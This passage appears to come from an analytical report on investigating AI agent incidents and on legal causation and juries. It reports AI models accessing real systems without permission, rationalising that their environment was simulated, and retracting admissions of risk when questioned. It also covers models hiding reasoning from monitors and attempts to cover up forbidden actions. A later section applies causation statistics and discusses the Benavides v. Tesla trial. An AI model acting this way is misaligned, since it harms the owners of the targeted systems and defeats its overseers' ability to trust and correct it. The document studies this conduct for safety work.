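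Investigators can also question the model. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and record the answer, usually many times. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of about 1,880, that figure had dropped to around 15%. This suggests that the model could see the risk when it committed to the plan, and that its later confidence did not come from better evidence.

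But the answers depend heavily on the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies, and in 27% when the investigators promised that its operators would not read the answer. When it admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in 7%. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access its target. When the investigators asked who exactly had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none.

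Some of these questions were leading. The investigators told the internal research model that it had explained away evidence that its situation was real, then asked whether that was biased. In every answer, the model at least partly conceded that it was. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have conceded even if the accusation were false, so the concession is weaker evidence than what the model did unprompted.

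### Changing the evidence

Investigators can also check whether the model could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic took each tool output from the Mythos 5 incident and showed it alone to a separate copy of the model, asking whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real at only 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% for the period in which it debated the question.

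The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies had to answer a question that the original was never asked. In 27% of its actions, the original did not address the matter. In another 72%, it did address the matter and described the output as part of a simulation. The model could recognise the evidence, but in context it drew the opposite conclusion.

Resampling tests whether the evidence affected what the model did. Investigators edit the transcript, rerun the model many times from the point of the edit, and count how often it takes the harmful step. The table gives some of Anthropic's results.

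| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the systems were real | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Continued to access the target in about 69% of reruns |
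| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established real business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Company's name made to look fictitious | Stopped in 0% |
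| Internal research model | Neutral text added to its reasoning | Stopped in 14% |
| Internal research model | Statement added to its reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |

With clues that the target was real, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Its conduct therefore did not depend on the reason it had given, that none of this was real, at least until the evidence became impossible to explain away. Opus 4.7 had written openly that its target was real, and its behaviour depended on permission.

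The most hopeful finding of July was that the internal research model had stopped on its own, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model nearly always continued. If it had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, the probability that it would stop within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If its decisions were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, a single run in which a model behaves well is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

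Edited reruns also have weaknesses. The original tools have usually changed since the incident, so another language model often has to simulate their responses. Even a full set of records can't restore a live website. A rerun that starts partway through also keeps whatever the model had already done. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the company inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

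*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes ways these edits can mislead investigators. If two causes are each enough to produce an action, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. An edit may also change more than the investigator intended. For example, deleting the insurer's message from the pharmacy transcript removes both a possible instruction and the information that the insurer has stopped paying for the drug. To separate their effects, the investigator could reword the message to keep the information but remove any request.

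Anthropic also built simulated exercises that ran from the start, which avoids the problem of inherited actions. In 150 runs of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But in every harmful run the model treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

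### Inside the model and its training

The methods so far examine only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Anthropic also used two tools that read the model's internal activity. A natural language autoencoder translates that activity into a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens scores how closely it resembles the activity that normally precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps".

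Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the translated activity contained signs that the environment was real, but the surrounding text did not. Activity associated with words of doubt was also slightly more common where the model called the environment simulated, at 11.6% of text positions compared with 8.2% in a comparison set. When the model answered questions by saying its actions were harmless, the translations consistently described it as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%).

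These effects are small, and the tools make mistakes. The autoencoder sometimes produces false details, and a translation such as "building a justification for continuing" may describe only what the model was visibly writing at the time, not any hidden knowledge. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own. It was less guarded in the document it published with Mythos 5, which reported that such analyses indicated the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them. A general finding like that might make an investigator suspicious, but it does not establish what happened in a particular run.

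Training records can show where a tendency might have come from. The company searched the records of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. In about 0.025% of attempts, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. A model that spends most of its training in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But these justifications became rarer as training went on, which is evidence against the simple theory that training rewarded them.

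The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and the company released that one. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, it continued training from the same midpoint with more of these exercises. That model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released version. The experiment is better evidence than a search through old data because it changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, though it concerns a general tendency rather than the particular run.

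### What the company concluded in September

According to the revised account, the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. They also showed recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a pattern of behaviour, whereas in law it usually means that a person consciously ignored a risk. Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias, and no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

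None of the three is clearly a mistake or clearly misalignment. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. Mythos 5 wrote that nothing was real, yet it could recognise the evidence when it saw it in isolation, and it carried on as the clues grew stronger. Whether it "knew" depends on what it means for a model to hold a belief, and the developer reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about this. If a court asked for a yes or no, the evidence would not support either answer.

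Anthropic says it still trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But a fact-finder in a dispute has reason to prefer resampling. In July the company drew a wrong conclusion from the written reasoning, and the reruns showed the error. Reruns also produce counts of actions, which an opponent with access to the model can check by running it again. Other language models did much of the counting in this case, but a grader's errors affect both sides of a comparison, so the company has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. None of this settles whether a judge would admit such results as expert evidence.

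### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published evidence of this on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, models had to solve maths problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The earlier models tested had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to cancel a refill takes much less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model like this could presumably decide without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

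Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. But OpenAI notes that this evidence also comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and says it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

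AI systems are clearly becoming harder to oversee, though the size of the problem in practice is unclear. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to map how oversight might deteriorate, including the investigation of incidents afterwards. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, write that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than AISI expected. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that monitorability should not be sacrificed for better capabilities.

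Tools that read a model's internal activity are not yet ready to replace its written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. He sees a growing need for forensic investigation because Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved notably, including by attacking real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. He gives the decline in written reasoning as a separate reason to improve tools that inspect internal activity. Translating this activity into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its live monitors on it, but his team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI likewise concludes that no other method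 can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Was the insurer's message necessary?

Counting a model's actions under changed conditions does not depend on what the model writes, so investigators will probably rely on it more in future cases. The counts still need interpretation. Suppose an investigator reruns the pharmacy agent 100 times with the insurer's message, and it cancels the refill in 80 runs. She reruns it another 100 times without the message, and it cancels in 30. In the real run, the message was there and the agent cancelled. She then has to estimate how probable it is that the agent would have left the refill alone in that run without the message.

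It is tempting to answer 50%, the difference between the two rates, but the question is only about runs that ended in a cancellation. Imagine that every run has a definite outcome with the message and a definite outcome without it. There are then four kinds of run, and the letters stand for their shares of the total:

| | Would cancel without the message | Would not cancel without it |
|---|---|---|
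| **Cancels with the message** | *a* | *b* |
| **Does not cancel with the message** | *c* | *d* |

The reruns show that *a* + *b* = 0.80 and *a* + *c* = 0.30. The message was necessary in the runs of type *b*, so the investigator wants *b* / (*a* + *b*), the share of actual cancellations that would not have happened without the message. She cannot observe this directly, because no run happens both with and without it.

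She can, however, limit it. Since *a* is at most 0.30, *b* is at least 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. And since only 20% of runs do not cancel with the message, *c* is at most 0.20. That makes *a* at least 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and *b* at most 0.70. Dividing by 0.80 gives

0.625 ≤ probability that the message was necessary ≤ 0.875.

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general result in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If *p*₁ is the rate with the suspected cause and *p*₀ is the rate without it, the probability of necessity is at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or zero if that fraction is negative, and at most (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or one if that fraction is greater than one. These are the tightest limits that the two rates alone allow. In this case the whole range is above one half, so on the civil standard the message was probably necessary.

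Now suppose the agent cancels in 50 of the 100 reruns without the message. The limits become 0.30/0.80 and 0.50/0.80, or 0.375 to 0.625. The probability that the message was necessary could then be above or below one half, and more reruns would not show which. With 70 cancellations, the range would be 0.125 to 0.375, and the investigator could say that the message was probably not necessary.

Assuming that the message never prevents a cancellation would settle the middle case, because *c* would then be zero and the answer would be exactly the lower limit, 0.375. An insurer facing a claim over its message would argue for this assumption, but it may not be true, because an odd message might sometimes make the agent stop and alert a pharmacist. The investigator could look for reruns in which that seems to happen. She might also rerun the agent with the original random seed to try to learn what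 this particular run would have done. But the result would depend on how the software turns random draws into words, and equally sound methods could give different answers.

The rates are estimates, so the lower limit of 0.625 is uncertain too. With 100 reruns in each condition, its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.73. With 1,000 in each and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.59 to 0.66. A civil court does not require 95% confidence, but an opponent would certainly point out that the first interval extends below 0.5, and extra reruns are cheap compared with a lawsuit.

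The 30 cancellations without any message matter as much to whoever has to repair the agent as the 80 with it. If the repair only blocked messages from insurers, the agent would still cancel this patient's refill almost a third of the time.

### The "doubling of risk" rule

Courts faced the same problem long before AI, in cases about people who fell ill after exposure to a drug or chemical. Many American courts have treated a doubled risk as the point at which statistics alone can show that the exposure more likely than not caused a claimant's illness. The rule comes from the lower limit above, the same formula used in the earlier stroke calculation. The message meets this test if the rates are 80% and 30%, but not if they are 80% and 50%.

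In *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000), the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the formula counts only the extra cases that appear in an exposed group, not all the cases in which the exposure played a part. Suppose a chemical brings on a disease five years early in people who would all have developed it eventually. A study that counts cases at the end of their lives would find no increase in risk, even though the chemical harmed every one of them. The formula therefore gives only a minimum, and a risk that falls short of doubling does not show that the exposure probably played no part. Statistics cannot give the actual probability without knowledge of how the disease develops.

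This also affects the earlier stroke calculation, in which 5 in 1,000 patients had a clot-related stroke without the drug and 2 in 1,000 with it. The 60% is exact only if the drug never causes a clot. Without that assumption, 60% is the minimum and the maximum is 100%, because data on a rare outcome don't lower the upper limit. If the rate with the drug is 3 in 1,000, the range is 40% to 100%.

The rule's defenders can reply that the claimant has the burden of proof, so if the range extends both above and below one half, she has not proved her case by statistics. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the exposure was harmless, and it is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a scan or a line in the agent's written reasoning.

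The objection about timing applies to the pharmacy too. The agent might cancel the refill whether or not it reads the message, but do so in the morning if it reads it and in the evening if it doesn't. If a pharmacist reviews the list at noon, that difference could decide whether anyone has a chance to stop the cancellation. An end-of-day count of cancellations would not show the difference. An epidemiologist cannot observe the same patient's life both with and without the chemical, but the investigator can rerun the agent with and without the message and record when each cancellation happens.

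## Juries

If the pharmacy patient's family sues in an American court, the investigator may have to explain her reruns to jurors who have never heard of resampling. The US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in most federal lawsuits for money, and nearly every state has a similar guarantee. Few other countries often use civil juries. In England and Wales, a judge alone decides almost every claim over an accident or a defective product.

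### What a jury decides and what it leaves unexplained

A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. A California civil jury has twelve members, and nine votes are enough for a verdict. The judge decides which evidence and experts the jurors may hear and explains the law to them. Jurors may not investigate for themselves.

In a general verdict, the jury states only who wins and how much they receive. Federal judges can instead ask the jury for written answers about particular facts, either alone (a special verdict) or alongside a general verdict. Under a proposed *Special Verdict Form* from *Huang v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash in California in 2018, jurors would have divided the fault among the parties they blamed, which could include Tesla and Caltrans, the state's transport department. The case settled in 2024 before a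 jury could fill in the form.

A jury answers only the questions it is given. In 2023, jurors in Riverside, California, found for Tesla in the first American trial over a death involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. They had to consider only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. They did not have to decide whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

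In the pharmacy case, the form might include questions on whether the agent was defective and whether the defect caused the death. It need not include one on why the agent cancelled the refill. Suppose four of twelve jurors think the agent obeyed the insurer's message, four think it confused two patients, and four think it took a shortcut to clear the backlog. All twelve could answer "yes, defective", even though eight of them reject each explanation. A judge could add a question about the reason, but each added question increases the risk that the jury will deadlock or contradict itself, which can mean a second trial.

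Jurors don't have to give reasons, and the federal rules of evidence mostly bar courts from asking them afterwards how they reached their verdict. Outsiders learn their reasons only from jurors who choose to talk. According to InsideEVs, after Tesla won another Autopilot trial in Los Angeles in 2023, jurors told Reuters that they blamed the distracted driver because Tesla had warned drivers about the system. By contrast, a federal judge who tries a case without a jury must set out findings of fact, which an appeals court can check.

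### Are some cases too complex for a jury?

In the 1970s, several American lawsuits over price-fixing and fraud grew so large that judges began to doubt whether a jury could follow them. A footnote in the Supreme Court's *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970) had suggested that the right to a jury depends partly on "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The argument against a jury in such cases runs:

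1. A fair trial needs a fact-finder who can understand the evidence and apply the law to it rationally.
2. In some cases a jury cannot do this.
3. A judge could.
4. In those cases, the right to a fair trial outweighs the right to a jury.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this reasoning in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980). American television makers claimed that Japanese competitors had conspired for decades to drive them out of business with low prices. The parties had exchanged millions of documents and expected a trial to last a year. The court held that a judge should refuse a jury if the case is too complex for jurors to understand the evidence and the law reasonably well and decide rationally. The judge should consider how large the case is, how difficult its concepts are, and whether its issues can be separated.

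The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, had rejected the argument a year earlier in *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), which concerned the collapse of a property company. The trial judge had expected a two-year trial with more than 100,000 pages of evidence and had refused a jury, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It did not believe any case was beyond a jury's abilities, and it expected lawyers to make their evidence understandable. It also found no exception for complexity in the Constitution's guarantee of a jury.

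The two courts also disagreed about judges. Most judges know no more about accounting than most jurors, so it is not obvious that a judge would do better. The Third Circuit answered that a judge has experience of long cases, can return to difficult evidence and can appoint a special master to help. The duty to write findings seems a stronger reason to prefer a judge, because written findings will often reveal a misunderstanding that might never come to light if a jury decided the case. But this is as much an argument for asking juries more detailed questions as for replacing them.

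*Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) is sometimes read as support for the complexity argument. Herbert Markman held a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's, and the dispute depended on what the patent meant by "inventory". A jury found that Westview had infringed the patent, but the trial judge read the word differently and overturned the verdict. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges should interpret patents, because they are better trained to interpret documents and because a patent should mean the same thing in every court. This is a version of the third premise, but it applies only to interpreting patents. Juries still decide whether a product infringes the patent once the judge has interpreted it.

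The Supreme Court has never adopted a general exception to the right to a jury for complex cases. In the Japanese case, it upheld a judge's power to end a weak conspiracy claim before trial, and no jury ever heard the evidence. English law does have such an exception, in the Senior Courts Act 1981. A few kinds of civil case normally carry a right to a jury, but a judge can hear them alone if they require a long examination of documents or a scientific investigation that would be inconvenient with a jury.

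The pharmacy case is small by these standards, but it is conceptually difficult. Jurors would have to understand why cancellation rates of 80% and 30% put the probability that the message was necessary between 62.5% and 87.5%. An American court would be unlikely to refuse a jury for that reason. Juries have decided other cases about software, including one in 2013 about Toyota's electronic throttle.

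### How well jurors understand the evidence

The second and third premises are partly empirical, and researchers have tested them since the 1950s. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge would usually have convicted. In about 4,000 personal injury trials, judges and juries agreed at nearly the same rate on who should win, and their disagreements favoured neither side. Disagreement was no more common when the judge considered the evidence difficult.

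Agreement is not the same as accuracy. In the civil trials, claimants won a little over half the time, so a judge and a jury deciding at random would have agreed in about half the cases. Suppose that a judge and a jury each have the same probability *p* of being right, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.78,

which makes *p* about 87%. If judges were always right, juries would be right 78% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, since a persuasive but mistaken expert could mislead both. In that case, high agreement would be compatible with much lower accuracy. The studies are better evidence that replacing juries with judges would change few verdicts than evidence that either gets them right.

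Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the comparison in more than 300 criminal trials in four American cities and counties and found essentially the same rate of agreement between judge and jury. Complexity explained little of the disagreement, whether the judge or the jurors rated it. Judges seemed to need less evidence than juries to convict.

Mock trials can test understanding directly, because the researchers know the correct answers. In *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2011), 480 people called for jury service in Delaware watched a video of a robbery trial and deliberated in groups of eight. Opposing experts testified about mitochondrial DNA from hairs. People inherit this DNA from their mothers and share it with maternal relatives and some strangers, so it can rule a suspect out but can't identify one person. The jurors understood the evidence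 moderately well overall, though some made mistakes about what mitochondrial DNA was and what the evidence implied. Jurors with more education and more science and mathematics courses did better, while those with reservations about science did worse.

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) asked 248 people eligible for jury service to read about a trial in which an expert described his own study. Some read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when a second factor had changed along with the one under test or when the experimenter could have biased the results. These findings suggest that a jury would notice if the investigator had never rerun the pharmacy agent without the insurer's message, but might not notice that deleting the whole message removes information as well as a possible instruction.

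Courts can give jurors more help by letting them take notes and ask questions. Heuer and Penrod (1994) persuaded judges in 33 states to allow or forbid these practices at random in 160 real trials. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed about the evidence, and neither practice caused the harms critics feared, such as delaying the trial or turning jurors into advocates. Notes did not clearly improve memory in these trials, but in a laboratory study of a complex injury case, ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1994) found that jurors who took notes remembered more of the important evidence and better distinguished strong claims from weak ones.

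The Delaware experiment also compared aids for jurors. Jurors gained modestly from a checklist that took them through the DNA evidence and from a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Taking notes and asking questions alone helped less, which makes sense because jurors who don't understand a concept may not know what to write down or ask. In the pharmacy case, a one-page explanation of the two cancellation rates, with wording agreed by both sides, would probably help jurors more than permission to take notes.

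### Whom people blame when an AI system is involved

Jurors who understand the evidence may still assign blame by habit. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than a human in the same role. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that legislators set the safety standards instead.

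Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that participants blamed users more for an AI system's mistake if the system had a manual mode, even though the users had not been using it. A vendor could exploit this by adding an approval button that few pharmacists have time to press.

Other experiments find the opposite bias. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 5,034 participants, in which another driver caused a crash. When the innocent vehicle was self-driving, people paid more attention to it and more readily imagined how it might have avoided the collision. They then held its maker more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. Taken together, these results suggest that people seem to blame a machine less when a human has visibly made a mistake, but can blame a machine that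 did nothing wrong because they expect more of it. They don't show that people generally favour or distrust AI.

People can also blame a professional more when an AI system caught what the professional missed. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked about 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms lowered that share to 49%. In the group's 2026 follow-up, about 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's finding available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had first read it without the AI.

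The same effect could appear in the pharmacy case. If the agent's log contained an ignored warning about the blood thinner, jurors might blame the pharmacist heavily unless somebody told them that the agent produced 200 such warnings a day. In most of these experiments, participants read a short description without hearing opposing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. The results are evidence of which way a fact shifts people's judgments, but not of what percentage a real jury would choose.

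### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known real verdict of this kind concerns a crash on April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

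The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records many facts that the parties agreed on. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert and recorded no reason. In three months, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, often stopping the car briefly to turn Autopilot back on. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

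McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He accepted that he was responsible for watching the road but said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes.

#### The missing data

After a crash, a Tesla packages data from its cameras and other systems into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. From May 2023, the claimants asked for this data and for the video that Tesla can make from it. Tesla said it had searched for the snapshot and concluded that the car never sent it. In August 2024, the claimants obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and a record showing that Tesla had received it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District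 of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

A hacker known online as greentheonly found the data in a copy of the control unit's memory while working at a Starbucks near Miami airport. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that he needed only minutes. The car had marked its own copy for deletion soon after the upload, as Teslas normally do. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably also deleted the copy in the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

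The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused because she found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what it had cost them to recover the data. The case depended heavily on luck, because police had kept the parts for five years and the hacker could still extract the data. He says that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not do the same after a new crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, advises people to let nobody touch the car's computer after a serious crash and to secure its memory card, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

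The jury watched a video, made from the recovered data, that shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers about 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. A car braking hard from that speed needs about 140 feet to stop. Braking instantly at the first detection might just have prevented the crash, while braking at the second would have reduced its force. The claimants also said that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from over 350 feet, which would have left ample room to stop.

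Both sides used this evidence. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that it showed how much time McGee would have had if he had been looking. The claimants' lawyer said it showed that the car had detected the end of the road and did not warn its driver. The recovered data settled what the car had detected but left open how it should have responded.

#### The verdict

Before trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and manufacturing defect, according to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. This left the claims of design defect and failure to warn. The claimants said the design lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

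The trial lasted three weeks. On August 1, 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury found that a defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had settled separately, so Tesla owed only its share of about $129 million in losses, which came to $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's side and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*.

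The 33% is a share of responsibility, not the jury's estimate of the chance that Autopilot caused the crash. Jurors could have been certain that the crash needed both a distracted driver and a badly designed system, and still have blamed the driver twice as much.

The jury also did not find that the software had malfunctioned. The claim of a manufacturing defect, meaning that McGee's car differed from its intended design, was no longer part of the case by the time of the trial. The jury could find for the claimants even if Autopilot had worked exactly as Tesla designed it. The jury did not explain the shutdown 1.65 seconds before impact or identify which of the three missing features mattered. The claimants' own expert, Alan Moore, had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked in this crash.

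Causation was difficult to prove because it depended partly on whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car that would not let him use Autopilot on that road. Mary Cummings, another expert for the claimants, conceded that he might have been distracted anyway and that a firm answer would be speculative. Investigators cannot test such a question by rerunning the driver, as they could with an AI agent.

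The jurors have not had to explain why they set the punitive damages so high, and observers disagree about the reason. Cummings told the press that the jury was punishing a cover-up of the data. Koopman pointed to Tesla's marketing and to the fact that the victims had never agreed to use its technology. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that the victims' status as third parties also affected the amount awarded. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing from Tesla for his own injuries.

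#### Tesla's position and the appeal

Tesla blames McGee alone. Before the trial, it said that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had played no part (Fortune, 2025). In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control, ignored repeated warnings and kept his foot on the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash at his speed. It also said that its design met or exceeded industry standards, and that punishing a company because a reckless driver misused a safety feature would discourage other companies from offering one.

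Tesla also objected to what the jury heard. The claimants presented three witnesses solely about the missing data and told jurors in closing that Tesla's handling of it showed "consciousness of guilt", although Bloom had found no proof of intent. They quoted statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that McGee had never heard. They also described other crashes, which the judge told the jury to use only as evidence of what Tesla had known. Tesla wants a new trial if even one of the claimants' theories fails, arguing that the jury might have relied on it.

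That last argument shows a drawback of broad questions. If the form had included a separate question about each missing feature, a court that rejected one theory could see whether the verdict still stood on another. The objection about the data also has some force. How a company handled records after a crash is weak evidence of whether its car was badly designed, though jurors could reasonably consider it when deciding how much to trust the company's witnesses.

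In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court upholds liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

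Business groups have also filed briefs for Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for imaginary hazards and risk being hit from behind. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, stresses that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The appeals court will consider whether the law permits the verdict and whether a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, but it won't decide the facts afresh.

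*Benavides* is also a poor guide to how often juries would blame Tesla, because few cases like it reach a jury. By the time of the verdict, Tesla had won two trials and settled at least four other cases. It has continued to settle, most recently in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A company has most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, and a settlement produces no findings.

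### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

No jury appears to have decided a case about a death linked to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's case came closest. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal court had scheduled a trial for November 2026, but in January Character.AI agreed to settle her case and similar ones from other families.

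The largest group of remaining cases is against OpenAI. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) left out one further case for the time being, which may be why some reports counted 13. Under coordination, one judge manages the preparation of all the cases, but they remain separate claims, and each family still has to prove what caused its own loss.

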